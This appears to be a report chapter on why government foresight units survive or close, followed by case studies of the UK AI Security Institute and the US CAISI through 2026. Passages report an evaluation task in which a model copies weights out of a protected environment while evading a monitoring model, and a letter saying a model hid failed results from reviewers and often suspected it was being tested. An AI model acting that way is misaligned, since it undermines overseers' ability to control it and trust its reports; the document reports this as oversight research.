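A change of government preceded seven of the nine closures or reorganisations, counting the British commissions separately. New leaders were less attached to bodies their opponents had founded or supervised, and could blame their predecessors for any waste. The pattern is suggestive, but it is weak evidence of how much elections endanger foresight units in general. The Office of Net Assessment, for example, survived nine changes of president before 2025, seven of them between parties.

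Several governments were looking for things to close because they needed to cut budgets, but that rarely explains why they chose foresight units, since none of these units cost enough to affect a national budget. Their small size mattered more because it left them with few staff, contractors or voters to defend them.

Foresight units that do their job well are especially prone to conflict. OTA's doubts about missile defence, Shoham's opinions on bills and the draft *Global Trends* report all challenged what powerful politicians wanted. A unit can avoid such conflicts by choosing safer subjects or softening its conclusions, but this makes it less useful. If its managers do this to secure the next budget, its work has drifted towards the short term, even if it still publishes reports about 2045.

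Defenders of long-term work sometimes give too little weight to complaints about performance. Late reports are of little use to legislators, and badly documented contracts are a management failure. But long-term work is also easy to accuse of poor performance because it has few early results to show. The sensible remedy for slow reports or bad records is usually a new director, stricter rules or faster interim findings. Hegseth's order at least included a plan to rebuild. Congress had similar options for OTA in 1995, including the House's plan for a smaller unit, but chose to close the office.

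Few of the politicians involved objected to long horizons as such. Gabbard, in her instruction to IARPA, is the clearest exception, and Carter, with his interest in near-term threats, is a milder one. Most closures were also part of reorganisations that affected bodies with much shorter horizons. The 2025 cuts at ODNI, for instance, reduced centres that dealt with cyber threats, weapons proliferation and foreign influence, which were all current concerns. To show that political cycles particularly disadvantage long-horizon work, researchers would have to compare the closure rate of foresight units with that of similarly small bodies doing near-term work under the same governments.

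## Government foresight units that lasted

Nobody seems to have made that comparison, but political scientists have counted how often governments close public bodies of all kinds. These counts are useful because closures usually get more news coverage than the routine reports of long-running units, so relying on memory can make closures seem more common than they are.

### How often governments close public bodies

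In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared the agencies inside US executive departments in 1923 and 1973. Of the 175 agencies that existed in 1923, 27 (about 15 per cent) had disappeared by 1973. The other 246 agencies in his sample of 421 started after 1923 and were included only because they still existed in 1973, so the sample left out any agency that opened and closed between those years. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, note that Kaufman acknowledged this bias. They add that many of his agencies performed core functions of the state, which tend to change less than newer functions.

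Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided the problem by following agencies from their foundation. He used the US government's official manual to identify 426 agencies that began between 1946 and 1997, of which 251 had closed by the end of 1997. That is 59 per cent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, although the figure in Lewis's own text is 62. His data cover 6,550 agency-years (one agency observed for one year), so the average risk of closure was just under 4 per cent a year, compared with the roughly 0.3 per cent implied by Kaufman's figures.

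Most of the gap probably comes from which agencies Kaufman and Lewis chose. Kaufman's were older and belonged to the main departments. Lewis's included independent agencies, temporary bodies for wars and economic crises, and many that presidents or departments had created without a statute.

Lewis also defined termination broadly, counting any agency that lost its name, location and function together, even if its staff and some of its work carried on elsewhere. For example, when Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, a new Surface Transportation Board took over its remaining duties. Governments often break up an agency but seldom give up its function. Breaking up a foresight unit is more likely to end its work than breaking up a regulator, because the unit may have none of the legal duties that a regulator usually passes to its successor.

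A closure risk of 4 per cent a year gives an agency about an 82 per cent chance of lasting five years. This is close to the most favourable case in the earlier renewal model, in which each renewal has a 95 per cent chance of success. But the estimate applies to whole agencies, and a surviving agency can still cancel a long project. Lewis also left out purely advisory bodies and most research institutions, so his sample contains few foresight units, though it does include the Office of Technology Assessment.

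### Hostile governments and legal protection

Lewis estimated that an agency's yearly risk of closure rose by about 67 per cent when the president belonged to a different party from the president in office when the agency was founded. The risk more than tripled when one party had controlled both the White House and Congress at the founding and the other party now controlled both. A yearly risk of 3 per cent would therefore rise to about 5 per cent in the first case and 10 per cent in the second. A change of majority in the House of Representatives made little difference by itself.

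Legal form mattered too. Agencies with a founding statute were about half as likely to close in a given year as those that the executive had created alone, a difference that Kaufman had not found. In a second study, Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, estimated how several legal protections changed an agency's chance of surviving 50 years:

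| Protection | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| No normal review of its budget request by the White House budget office | About 60% | About 20% |
| Fixed terms for its leaders | About 35% | About 25% |
| A founding statute | 20 to 30 percentage points higher | – |

Requiring party balance among an agency's leaders more than doubled its chance of lasting 50 years. The evidence for fixed terms was the weakest of the four. All the 50-year figures are largely extrapolations, because the data cover only 1946 to 1997 and few agencies could have reached that age.

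Lewis argued that agencies protected from the president last longer because their work stays close to what the typical member of Congress wants, which gives Congress less reason to close them. He preferred this to the more obvious explanation that legal protections make closure harder. He inferred it from which agencies survived and did not measure what they produced. The Office of Technology Assessment fits his account well. Its legal protections, which included exemption from White House budget review, did not save it when Congress itself turned hostile.

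Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that the risk of closure for US federal agencies peaked about five years after they started. They argued that politicians need time to learn how an agency performs before they act. They also found fewer closures when the federal deficit was high. Closing an agency costs money at first, for severance pay and the transfer of its work, so a government short of cash may put it off.

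Boin and colleagues studied 63 agencies created in Franklin Roosevelt's first term, 16 of which still existed in 2007. Because the same president and party created them all during the same economic crisis, differences in their political origins are less likely to distort the comparison. Being founded by statute had no detectable effect on survival. Independence from other agencies raised the risk of closure at first and reduced it only after about five and a half years. Having a board or commission at the top began to help after about six and a half. Democrats, whose party had founded the agencies, carried out 83 per cent of the closures. A sample of 63 could easily miss a moderate effect, but the study gives reason to doubt that any single legal feature protects an agency throughout its life.

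*Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2014) examined 723 British arm's-length bodies, which work at some distance from ministers, between 1985 and 2008. A change of party had no effect on the risk of closure. This surprised Greasley and Hanretty, because a British government with a majority can normally pass a repeal, so a statute should offer less protection than in the United States and a change of party should be more dangerous. Regulators lasted longer than other bodies, as did bodies with certain legal forms, including executive bodies with their own legal personality. High government debt went with more closures, the opposite of the American result for deficits.

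The finding about parties deserves caution, because the governing party changed only once in those years, in 1997, and the data end before the cull of public bodies in 2010. In *The Politics of Agency Death*, James, Petrovsky and colleagues (2015) studied executive agencies, which Greasley and Hanretty had excluded, between 1989 and 2012. They found that ministers tended to close agencies that previous ministers had created, especially those that attracted heavy media attention. In Britain, a new minister may therefore threaten an agency as much as a new party does. *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization*, a study of Swedish agencies from 1960 to 2014, offers a motive, which is that governments often reorganise to undo the protections their predecessors built in.

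### Five bodies that lasted

The following foresight units and related bodies have survived under very different arrangements.

| Body and starting year | Legal basis | Source of money | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee for the Future, Finland (1993) | Parliament's rules; permanent since 2000 | Parliament's budget | Parliament |
| Sitra, Finland (1967) | Its own statute | Returns on an endowment | Parliament, through a supervisory board of its members |
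| Centre for Strategic Futures, Singapore (2009) | No statute | Budget of the Prime Minister's Office | Prime Minister's Office |
| Scientific Council for Government Policy, Netherlands (1972) | Act of 1976 | Budget of the prime minister's ministry | The government, which sends its reports to parliament |
| Future Generations Commissioner, Wales (2016) | Act of 2015 | Grant from the Welsh Government | Welsh ministers and the Senedd, the Welsh parliament |

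Finland's Committee for the Future has 17 members of parliament from across the parties. Once in each parliamentary term, the government presents a report on the country's long-term future, and the committee drafts parliament's reply. The committee's clearest effect is on this routine, which governments of different parties have kept up for three decades. Its influence on particular laws is much harder to find, as it rarely examines bills and has no control over spending. But it is unusually safe from abolition, because every election fills it with members of the new parliament, and a new majority therefore has no reason to see it as its opponents' creation.

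The Finnish parliament created Sitra, an innovation fund, to mark 50 years of independence. Sitra pays for foresight, research and experiments from its investment returns, so it does not need money from the yearly state budget. This protects it from routine budget cuts, but a determined majority in parliament could still amend the law and take back the capital. In 2016 Sitra led work on a national plan for a circular economy, in which people reuse materials instead of discarding them, and the government adopted a circular economy programme in 2021. Sitra probably contributed to that decision, but the European Union was pressing its members in the same direction.

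Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures has no statute or independent funding. Defence ministry officials had used scenarios since the 1980s, and the SARS epidemic of 2003 strengthened the case for looking further ahead. The centre studies possible blind spots and trains other civil servants. By 2013 about 150 public officers across the government were doing futures work, which is good evidence that the practice had spread but not that it had improved policy.

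Attempts to show such an improvement have been weak. School of International Futures' *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021) points out that Singapore recovered from the global financial crisis faster and more fully than other countries. Many other things about Singapore could explain this, and the centre opened only in 2009, when the crisis was well under way. The government also clearly failed to prepare for COVID-19 in crowded dormitories for migrant workers, where the virus spread rapidly in 2020. It later accepted in its own review that it should have handled the dormitories better. The centre's survival is easier to explain, because the same party has governed Singapore since 1959.

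The Dutch Scientific Council for Government Policy advises on developments that may affect society in the long term. Its members serve five-year terms and choose their own subjects after consulting the prime minister. In a 2015 report, the council urged governments not to interfere with the "public core" of the internet, the basic protocols and infrastructure that everyone depends on. Dutch diplomats took up the idea, and the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 gave the EU's cybersecurity agency a role in protecting that core.

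The council has also survived giving unpopular advice. In 2006 it argued that Islamic political movements were not inherently incompatible with democracy. Several prominent politicians attacked the report, but the council continued under the same statute.

The Welsh commissioner advises public bodies on their legal duty to consider future generations, and can review their conduct and make recommendations. The office costs roughly £1.5 million a year. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a £1.4 billion motorway around Newport. First Minister Mark Drakeford rejected the road in 2019 against a planning inspector's advice, citing its cost and environmental damage. Howe's objection may have strengthened the environmental case, but Drakeford might well have rejected the road anyway.

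The commissioner cannot overrule a decision, and the courts have given the Act little force. When campaigners tried to use it to stop a school closure, a High Court judge called its duty "deliberately vague, general and aspirational" and refused permission for the argument to proceed.

### Legal form or political support

The five bodies offer some support for the view that legal protection and independent funding keep a unit from being closed. Sitra has outlasted almost every comparable body, and the Dutch council's critics in 2006 would have needed a new law to abolish it because it had its own statute. James and colleagues also found that British agencies that relied less on government budget allocations had some protection from closure.

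But legal protection and political support are hard to separate. Legislators are more likely to give a statute or an endowment to a body they already value, and such a body might have survived anyway. Lewis tried to account for this by controlling for the political conditions when each agency was created, and the advantage of a statute remained. The advantage disappeared in the Roosevelt-era group, where those conditions varied much less. A unit can survive without legal protection as long as its patrons stay in power, as Singapore's centre has, and a statute can fail to protect a unit once its patrons lose power, as happened in Israel and Hungary.

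None of the five units has clearly had a hostile party take full control of the institution it serves, as happened to the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Finland and the Netherlands are normally governed by coalitions, and a new coalition usually keeps at least one party from the old one. Labour led every Welsh government from 1999 until the election of May 2026, so the leading party did not change during the commissioner's first ten years. The units may have lasted as much because of this political continuity as because of their design.

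It seems most likely that political support determines whether anyone tries to close a unit, while legal form affects how quickly and quietly they can do it. Delay can help a unit survive, because a minister who must win a parliamentary vote may decide that closing a small foresight unit isn't worth the trouble, or may leave office first. A statute protects a unit much less when its opponents already have the votes.

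Reviews of foresight practice put more weight on demand from policymakers. The School of International Futures reviewed foresight in eight countries, including Finland, the Netherlands and Singapore, for the UK's Government Office for Science and concluded that no single feature was enough. Lasting systems combined units near the centre of government with skilled staff elsewhere, senior champions and a few regular exercises that policymakers helped carry out. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has similarly recommended both dedicated foresight institutions and a culture of foresight in existing ones.

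This advice comes largely from interviews with practitioners and from countries with established foresight work. Without comparable countries where foresight collapsed, we cannot tell whether the failures had the same features. The School of International Futures also recommends that units support short-term work with a long-term perspective. This is a sensible way to win allies, but a unit that became very good at it could end up spending most of its time on this year's problems, leaving less for long-horizon work.

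### Survival without influence

A unit can also last because it has become harmless, and closing it would save little and might cause embarrassment. Finland's committee could be suspected of this because it has so little to do with bills and budgets, although it may influence members' thinking in ways that leave no record.

There is better evidence that a unit is useful when it has told a government something unwelcome and someone has then acted differently. The Dutch council gave unwelcome advice in 2006, and its internet report led to something like a change in action. The Welsh commissioner may have done both over the motorway. Even good foresight often fails this test. Many governments' foresight exercises had identified pandemics as a major risk before 2020, but the School of International Futures found that governments had not acted on the warnings or kept their attention on them.

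Survival is a poor guide to quality even where performance is easier to measure. James and colleagues found that British executive agencies that did worse against their official targets were no more likely to close. The agencies that replaced the closed ones performed no better.

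## The UK AI Security Institute, 2023 to 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has outlasted two prime ministers, a change of governing party and the department that housed it, and its budget has grown throughout. Ministers have renamed it, removed one subject from its remit and added others. Comparing its published work before and after each of these events gives some indication of whether politics or budgets changed what it did.

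### The taskforce and the founding remit

Rishi Sunak's government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, with an initial £100 million. Its first brief was to work on safety, build British capability in large AI models and try out such models in public services. By September it had become the Frontier AI Taskforce and focused on the dangers of the most advanced models. This was probably the biggest change of direction in the body's history, and it happened in five months under one prime minister, with no election or budget in between. During those months, leading researchers publicly warned of catastrophic risks, and Sunak decided to host an international summit on AI safety.

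The institute replaced the taskforce in November 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its early evaluations would probably cover four areas:

- misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons;
- societal impacts, including biased outputs, discrimination, manipulation and harm to democracy;
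- the security of AI systems, mainly whether determined users can break their safeguards;
- loss of control, including a system's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

In discussing loss of control, the department added that evaluators might track whether people could use AI systems to create more powerful ones. AISI's letter to the prime minister in November 2026 concerned the same possibility, which had therefore been in the institute's remit from the start. The department also expected the institute's research to range from tools that governments could use quickly to exploratory safety work that companies might neglect.

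The government promised to repeat the taskforce's 2024/25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. This was a longer commitment than most research units get, but the condition allowed ministers to withdraw it.

The AI Security Institute's early work was narrower than its remit. Its first published results covered misuse, the abilities of AI agents and safeguards. It also coordinated an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An early case study on bias checked whether language models gave different career advice to people of different sexes and social classes. But misuse dominated the published tests well before any minister told the institute to concentrate on it.

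### The 2024 election

Sunak called a general election on 22 May 2024. Six days later, the House of Commons science committee praised the institute's researchers and urged the next government to keep enabling it to recruit, according to Research Professional News. The committee also worried that the institute could not get access to developers' future models.

Labour won the election in July. In August the new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, but it left the institute alone. Its name and remit stayed the same for another seven months. In Lewis's American data, a change of party made closure more likely, but Labour had never opposed the institute, and the party's manifesto had promised binding rules for the companies whose models the institute tested.

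### The renaming of February 2025

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee by letter that the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would gain a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office and take a leading role in testing models from any country. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other programmes in his department would handle.

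In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament on the same day, Kyle (2025) said that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". The claim is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which listed biased outputs and discrimination among the things to evaluate. It more accurately describes the tests the institute had published.

Critics saw the change as a move towards the military. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* pointed to the institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, and argued that using advanced AI in defence creates security risks of its own. American politics may also have influenced the change. Three days before Kyle's announcement, US Vice-President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. Kyle did not mention this,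 but cited a clear rise over the previous 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security.

Kyle announced the renaming and defended it on its merits, so it was an open political choice. It also does not fit the direction the drift hypothesis predicts. Bias is a near-term harm that is easy to report, since an evaluator can count how often a model treats two groups differently. Dropping bias moved the institute away from one near-term harm, although the criminal misuse team moved it towards others.

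The 2025 spending review may still have influenced the change. The government was preparing it at the time, and a body concerned with weapons and crime may find it easier to win money from the Treasury than one concerned with safety in general. No public document shows that this influenced Kyle, although he wrote that the change brought the institute into line with public expectations.

### The research agenda before and after

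techUK (2025), a trade association for technology companies, covered the renamed institute's research on 6 May 2025. The agenda published that spring, the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, divided its risk research into six domains. The table compares it with the founding paper.

| Subject | Founding paper, November 2023 | Research agenda, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Part of the first evaluation area | A separate domain with more than 80 automated tests |
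| Chemical and biological misuse | Part of the first evaluation area | A separate domain, with details withheld |
| Fraud and other crime | Cyber-crime only | A separate domain |
| Bias and discrimination | Named under societal impacts | Not among the six domains |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Named under misuse and societal impacts | A separate domain, called human influence |
| Wider effects on society | Named under societal impacts | A separate domain, called societal resilience |
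| Loss of control | One of four evaluation areas | A separate domain, called autonomous systems, with research on solutions alongside it |

Much of the AI Security Institute's earlier work on societal impacts continued under new names, but its work on bias clearly did not. In April 2026 the institute published research on reducing sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. In May it announced a partnership with Microsoft that included research on societal resilience.

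Ministers gave the six domains unequal weight in public. When a peer asked in October 2025 whether the institute would gain regulatory powers, the government's reply, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute*, gave cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems as examples, but not human influence or societal resilience. The research agenda used almost the same short list to describe its approach, so the order of priority may have come from AISI itself.

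Work on loss of control became more concrete after the renaming. AISI had built 50 tasks to test whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet without help. In one task, the system must copy a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) out of a protected environment while completing a legitimate job, without alerting a second model that monitors it. AISI researchers also borrowed methods from the nuclear and aviation industries to trace how a control system might fail.

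The alignment team at the AI Security Institute (AISI) took on a more distant problem. In a post about the team's agenda, AISI said it studied AI systems that could cause extreme harm by pursuing a course of action humans do not control. AISI judged that no known technical remedy would be reliable once AI surpassed general human ability. The team planned to sketch "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and look for the steps it could not justify. It would then turn those gaps into well-defined problems for specialists in fields such as theoretical computer science.

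AISI said its programme changed over time because of shifts in AI capabilities and risks, and because of "government and international priorities". It did not say which changes had which cause. It also said it could not publish the full scope of its methods and objectives because the work was sensitive.

### Grants and the Alignment Project

The government had announced £8.5 million of grants in May 2024 for research on "systemic AI safety", meaning how to protect institutions and infrastructure as AI spreads through society. After the renaming, new grants focused more on the AI systems themselves. A Challenge Fund for research on safeguards and human oversight opened in March 2025, and the Alignment Project followed in July.

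The Alignment Project was AISI's largest commitment to long-horizon work. It asked applicants to find ways to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if the systems tried to, or to design systems that would not try. *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (Tech.eu, 2025) lists Canada's AI Safety Institute, the American philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and two British public research funders among the project's partners. In it, Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, calls alignment one of the most "urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time". Shafi Goldwasser, a theoretical computer scientist, joined Bengio on the advisory board.

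The security label does not seem to have hindered the fund. The UK government's announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, presented the fund as a way to protect citizens and as part of the "Plan for Change", Labour's programme for the whole parliament. By February 2026 the fund had reached about £27 million, more than three times the 2024 grants, although companies and foundations supplied some of the money. AISI later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, so the growth may not have continued.

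### The 2025 spending review

In June 2025 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, gave AISI £240 million in the spending review, according to *UK spending review*, an article by the international law firm Pinsent Masons. That would come to £80 million a year over three years or £60 million a year over four. AISI later reported a figure between the two, £66 million a year. The settlement gave the institute more money than the taskforce had started with, and more secure funding than any American counterpart could expect.

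The review gave generous funding to AI in general, including up to £500 million for a unit to support British AI companies and up to £750 million for the Edinburgh supercomputer, which the same government had shelved less than a year earlier. Mark Ferguson of Pinsent Masons judged that the technology department had probably done best of all, with average growth of 7.4 per cent a year, but a new prime minister abolished the department thirteen months after the review.

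### The move to the Cabinet Office

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, without a general election. Within days he divided the technology department's work among other departments. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) records that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments. A new AI Taskforce, with a prime ministerial adviser, would lead AI strategy from the same part of government. The taskforce's stated aims were growth, prosperity and better public services. The government gave AISI no new remit.

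Several people who worked with the government expected disruption. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, quoted a consultant who had given up on getting work done before September or October while officials found out whom they now worked for. Ball also reported that three parts of government now shared AI policy, and that it was unclear how much of it the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would oversee. Narayan had gained the right to attend cabinet.

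There are only weak signs of disruption at AISI. In September the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The delay coincided with the reorganisation, but also with the summer holidays. On 1 December, AISI still described itself on its website as part of the abolished department.

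AISI also lost a full-time leader. Jade Leung had been its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, which linked its researchers directly to the head of government. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would leave both full-time roles at the end of September for personal reasons. She stayed on as AISI's vice-chair and as a security adviser to the taskforce, and the government said it would appoint a new adviser to the prime minister in due course. Nothing published connects her decision to the reorganisation.

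The AI Security Institute (AISI) continued its testing, and on 1 December 2026 it published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Most such exercises contain planted weaknesses, but Zero Energy had no planted route in and its designers had reviewed it for security, so a model had to find its own way through. Both models succeeded with their cyber safeguards switched off, on what AISI described as its hardest network to date.

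### The extra £120 million

The chancellor, John Healey, announced the additional £120 million for AISI on 24 October 2026, ahead of the Budget and after a summer of security incidents during model testing. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes the money's purpose as testing and research, including the development of technical standards. The announcement did not give a spending period. The money would nearly double AISI's annual budget of £66 million if spread over two years, but would increase it by only a little more than a third if spread over five.

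Most of the other security money in the package went to defences against specific threats:

| Recipient | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Detecting biological threats and developing medical countermeasures |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing, research and technical standards |
| National vulnerability centre | £70 million | Finding weaknesses in infrastructure |
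| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Using AI agents in cyber defence |

AISI received about 29 per cent of this £415 million. The rest paid for work on cyber and biological threats, much of which should produce results that ministers can report fairly soon. The government's overall AI security spending may therefore have tilted towards near-term harms even if AISI's own work did not. But if new bodies take over cyber and biological defence, AISI may be freer to study problems that nobody else in government covers.

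### What grew, what shrank and what remains unknown

AISI's total budget grew after both changes of prime minister. Its grants for alignment research and its published cyber testing grew, and it gained a team working on criminal misuse. Research on loss of control began as one paragraph in a founding paper and grew to include a benchmark, a research team and a grant fund.

Bias and discrimination disappeared from the list of priorities. The work on them had been small, and Kyle assigned the subject to other programmes in his department. That department no longer exists, so the subject may have lost its place in government twice in 18 months.

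Public documents do not show how AISI divides its budget, staff or computing time among its teams, which is the information most needed to test for drift. A count of publications would be a poor substitute, because cyber tests produce a paper with every major model release, while a theoretical project may produce one in three years, and because AISI withholds its work on dangerous science.

### The letter of November 2026

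De Zoete and AISI's research director, Nate Burnikell, signed the four-page letter to Burnham on 29 November 2026. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes it at some length. They wrote that nobody knows how to ensure that an AI model consistently does what its developers intend. They also warned that AI systems could take over more of the work of building new AI, and speed it up, just as people became less able to monitor those systems.

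The directors supported their warning about something that nobody can yet measure partly with figures, including evidence that AI companies were already handing over research to AI. Anthropic reported that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. AISI had also found that GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers and suspected it was being tested in 85 per cent of runs. If a model can detect a test, its good behaviour during the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

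On 30 November, Burnham read two passages aloud to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. The transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) differs from press reports on one point. A Reuters story in The Straits Times attributed to AISI the judgement that recursive self-improvement had come a lot closer in recent months. In the transcript, those words come after the quotation and appear to be Burnham's own. The AISI passage he quoted was more cautious, citing evidence that the use of AI was accelerating development but describing how far this would go as "highly uncertain".

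Burnham responded quickly. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) records that he had asked AISI to publish the letter that afternoon. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said he would seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would rest on four principles:

- humans can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene;
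- developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves good purposes, and developers keep it away from people who would misuse it.

AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and would offer companies independent evaluations of their models. None of this gave AISI new legal powers, and no additional money for long-horizon research was announced.

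### Evidence against drift, and dependence on one leader

By November 2026, AISI had been through an election, a renaming, a spending review and the loss of its parent department, but its directors still chose to stress in their letter a danger they could not quantify and the limits of their own field's methods. A letter about cyberattacks would have been topical and easy to defend, because more AI-assisted attacks had reached the National Cyber Security Centre that month than in the previous six months combined, a trend any minister could understand. AISI also started the Alignment Project after the renaming and within weeks of a budget settlement, when a body under pressure might have looked for quicker results. Both choices count against a simple story of drift, which predicts that a body with this history would retreat to safe, countable work.

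Burnham's conduct also fits poorly with the idea that new leaders neglect what their opponents founded. Four months after dismantling the department that Sunak, a Conservative, had created, he told the committee that Sunak deserved credit for establishing the institute, and called it "a global asset". His opinion of each body seems to have mattered more than who founded it.

The letter is weaker as evidence of independence. Burnham had said in September that he would put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and he spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the date on the letter. He told MPs that he had taken considerable advice before speaking. AISI's directors may therefore have known that he wanted to make a major statement and that a strong warning would be welcome. There is no sign that they altered their findings to suit him, but a letter that supports a leader's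 plans is easier to send. A better test would be a warning that embarrassed the government, such as a finding that a model central to its growth plans was unsafe.

Burnham's interest was also recent. In his first week he listed his priorities as the cost of living, regional devolution and social care. In November he called the rise of AI as an issue since he took office "unbelievable". A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before the hearing, probably carried out with the help of AI, had added to the urgency. Attention that grew this quickly could fade as quickly, or shift to another subject after a different kind of crisis.

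AISI now has more to lose if that happens. When it belonged to the technology department, a secretary of state could defend it in cabinet even if the prime minister had little interest in AI. In the Cabinet Office it is closer to the prime minister, who can act on its advice within a day, as Burnham did. But a successor with other priorities could move it again by announcement and let the cabinet committee lapse. The £240 million settlement offers some protection until the next spending review, though ministers could still redirect the work it pays for.

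Strong support from a leader can also shorten a public body's time horizon. The G20 meeting in Miami was due on 14 and 15 December, so AISI had about two weeks after Burnham's announcement to publish details of the standards. Britain's presidency would then run through 2027, with a leaders' summit in November. Burnham had also offered AISI's expertise to other governments and companies. Much of this work would be valuable, but it would follow a diplomatic calendar and need some of the senior researchers who lead the institute's long-term projects.

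## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, 2023 to 2026

CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, has had much less money and no multi-year funding settlement. Since 2023 its founding director has left, the president has revoked the executive order behind its creation, and its name no longer includes the word "safety". But it has kept most of its testing work, and in 2026 the same president asked Congress to more than double its budget.

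### The safety institute under Biden

Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Two days later his administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, which would do much of the work the order assigned to the Commerce Department. The department set it up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) without a statute. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, became its first director in February 2024. Two months later Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, became its head of AI safety. His appointment was an early sign that the institute meant to study more than immediate misuse.

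In May 2024 the institute adopted the goals of advancing the science of AI safety, spreading good safety practice, and supporting other organisations working on it. Its mission covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. In August, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. By the end of the year, it and the British institute had jointly tested models from both companies.

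### Repeal, departures and a new name

Donald Trump won the election that November and revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The institute stayed open because it operated under the Commerce Department's own powers, but it lost the instructions that had given it much of its work. Kelly left in February. The administration was also dismissing recently hired staff across the government, which threatened the institute because it was little more than a year old.

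Posts in NIST's laboratory account fell from 2,675 in the 2025 financial year to 2,450 in 2026, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. Posts for AI, which include CAISI's, rose from 81 to 93. Many of the AI posts were empty, however. In 2025 the programme had the equivalent of only 67 full-time staff.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name and role in June 2025. In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations" for too long. The institute never had regulatory powers, so his complaint about regulation was largely misdirected, although voluntary guidelines can still influence companies.

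Lutnick made CAISI industry's main contact in government for testing. He also gave it the tasks of comparing American AI with that of foreign adversaries, looking for hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems, and helping to resist foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome. Its national security testing would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

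The word "demonstrable" comes close to the definition of a reportable harm. Lutnick was telling CAISI to put dangers its staff could already show ahead of dangers they could only argue for. He made this political choice in a public statement, but he did not explain why risks that nobody can yet demonstrate deserve less attention.

### What stopped, continued and moved

In a presentation of March 2026, NIST listed five focus areas for CAISI:

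- support the spread and adoption of AI throughout the American economy;
- shape the international environment to support the adoption of American AI;
- track strategic competition with China on AI;
- support the secure deployment of American AI;
- protect American AI from adversaries.

The first three items on the list concern adoption or competition. Secure deployment is closest to the founding mission, and none of the five items mentions harm to the public or individual rights. The work NIST described in the same presentation had changed less than the list suggests.

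| Type of work | Under the safety institute | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for cyber, chemical and biological misuse | A main subject of early tests | Continued with other federal agencies |
| Access to models before release | Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Continued through agreements with leading developers |
| Security of AI agents | First hijacking experiments | Expanded |
| Chinese models and competition | A minor subject | A core task |
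| Harms to individual rights | Part of the mission | Outside the focus areas; another NIST laboratory studies wider effects of AI |
| Interpretability and control | Part of the science of AI safety | Mainly a task for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with help from CAISI |

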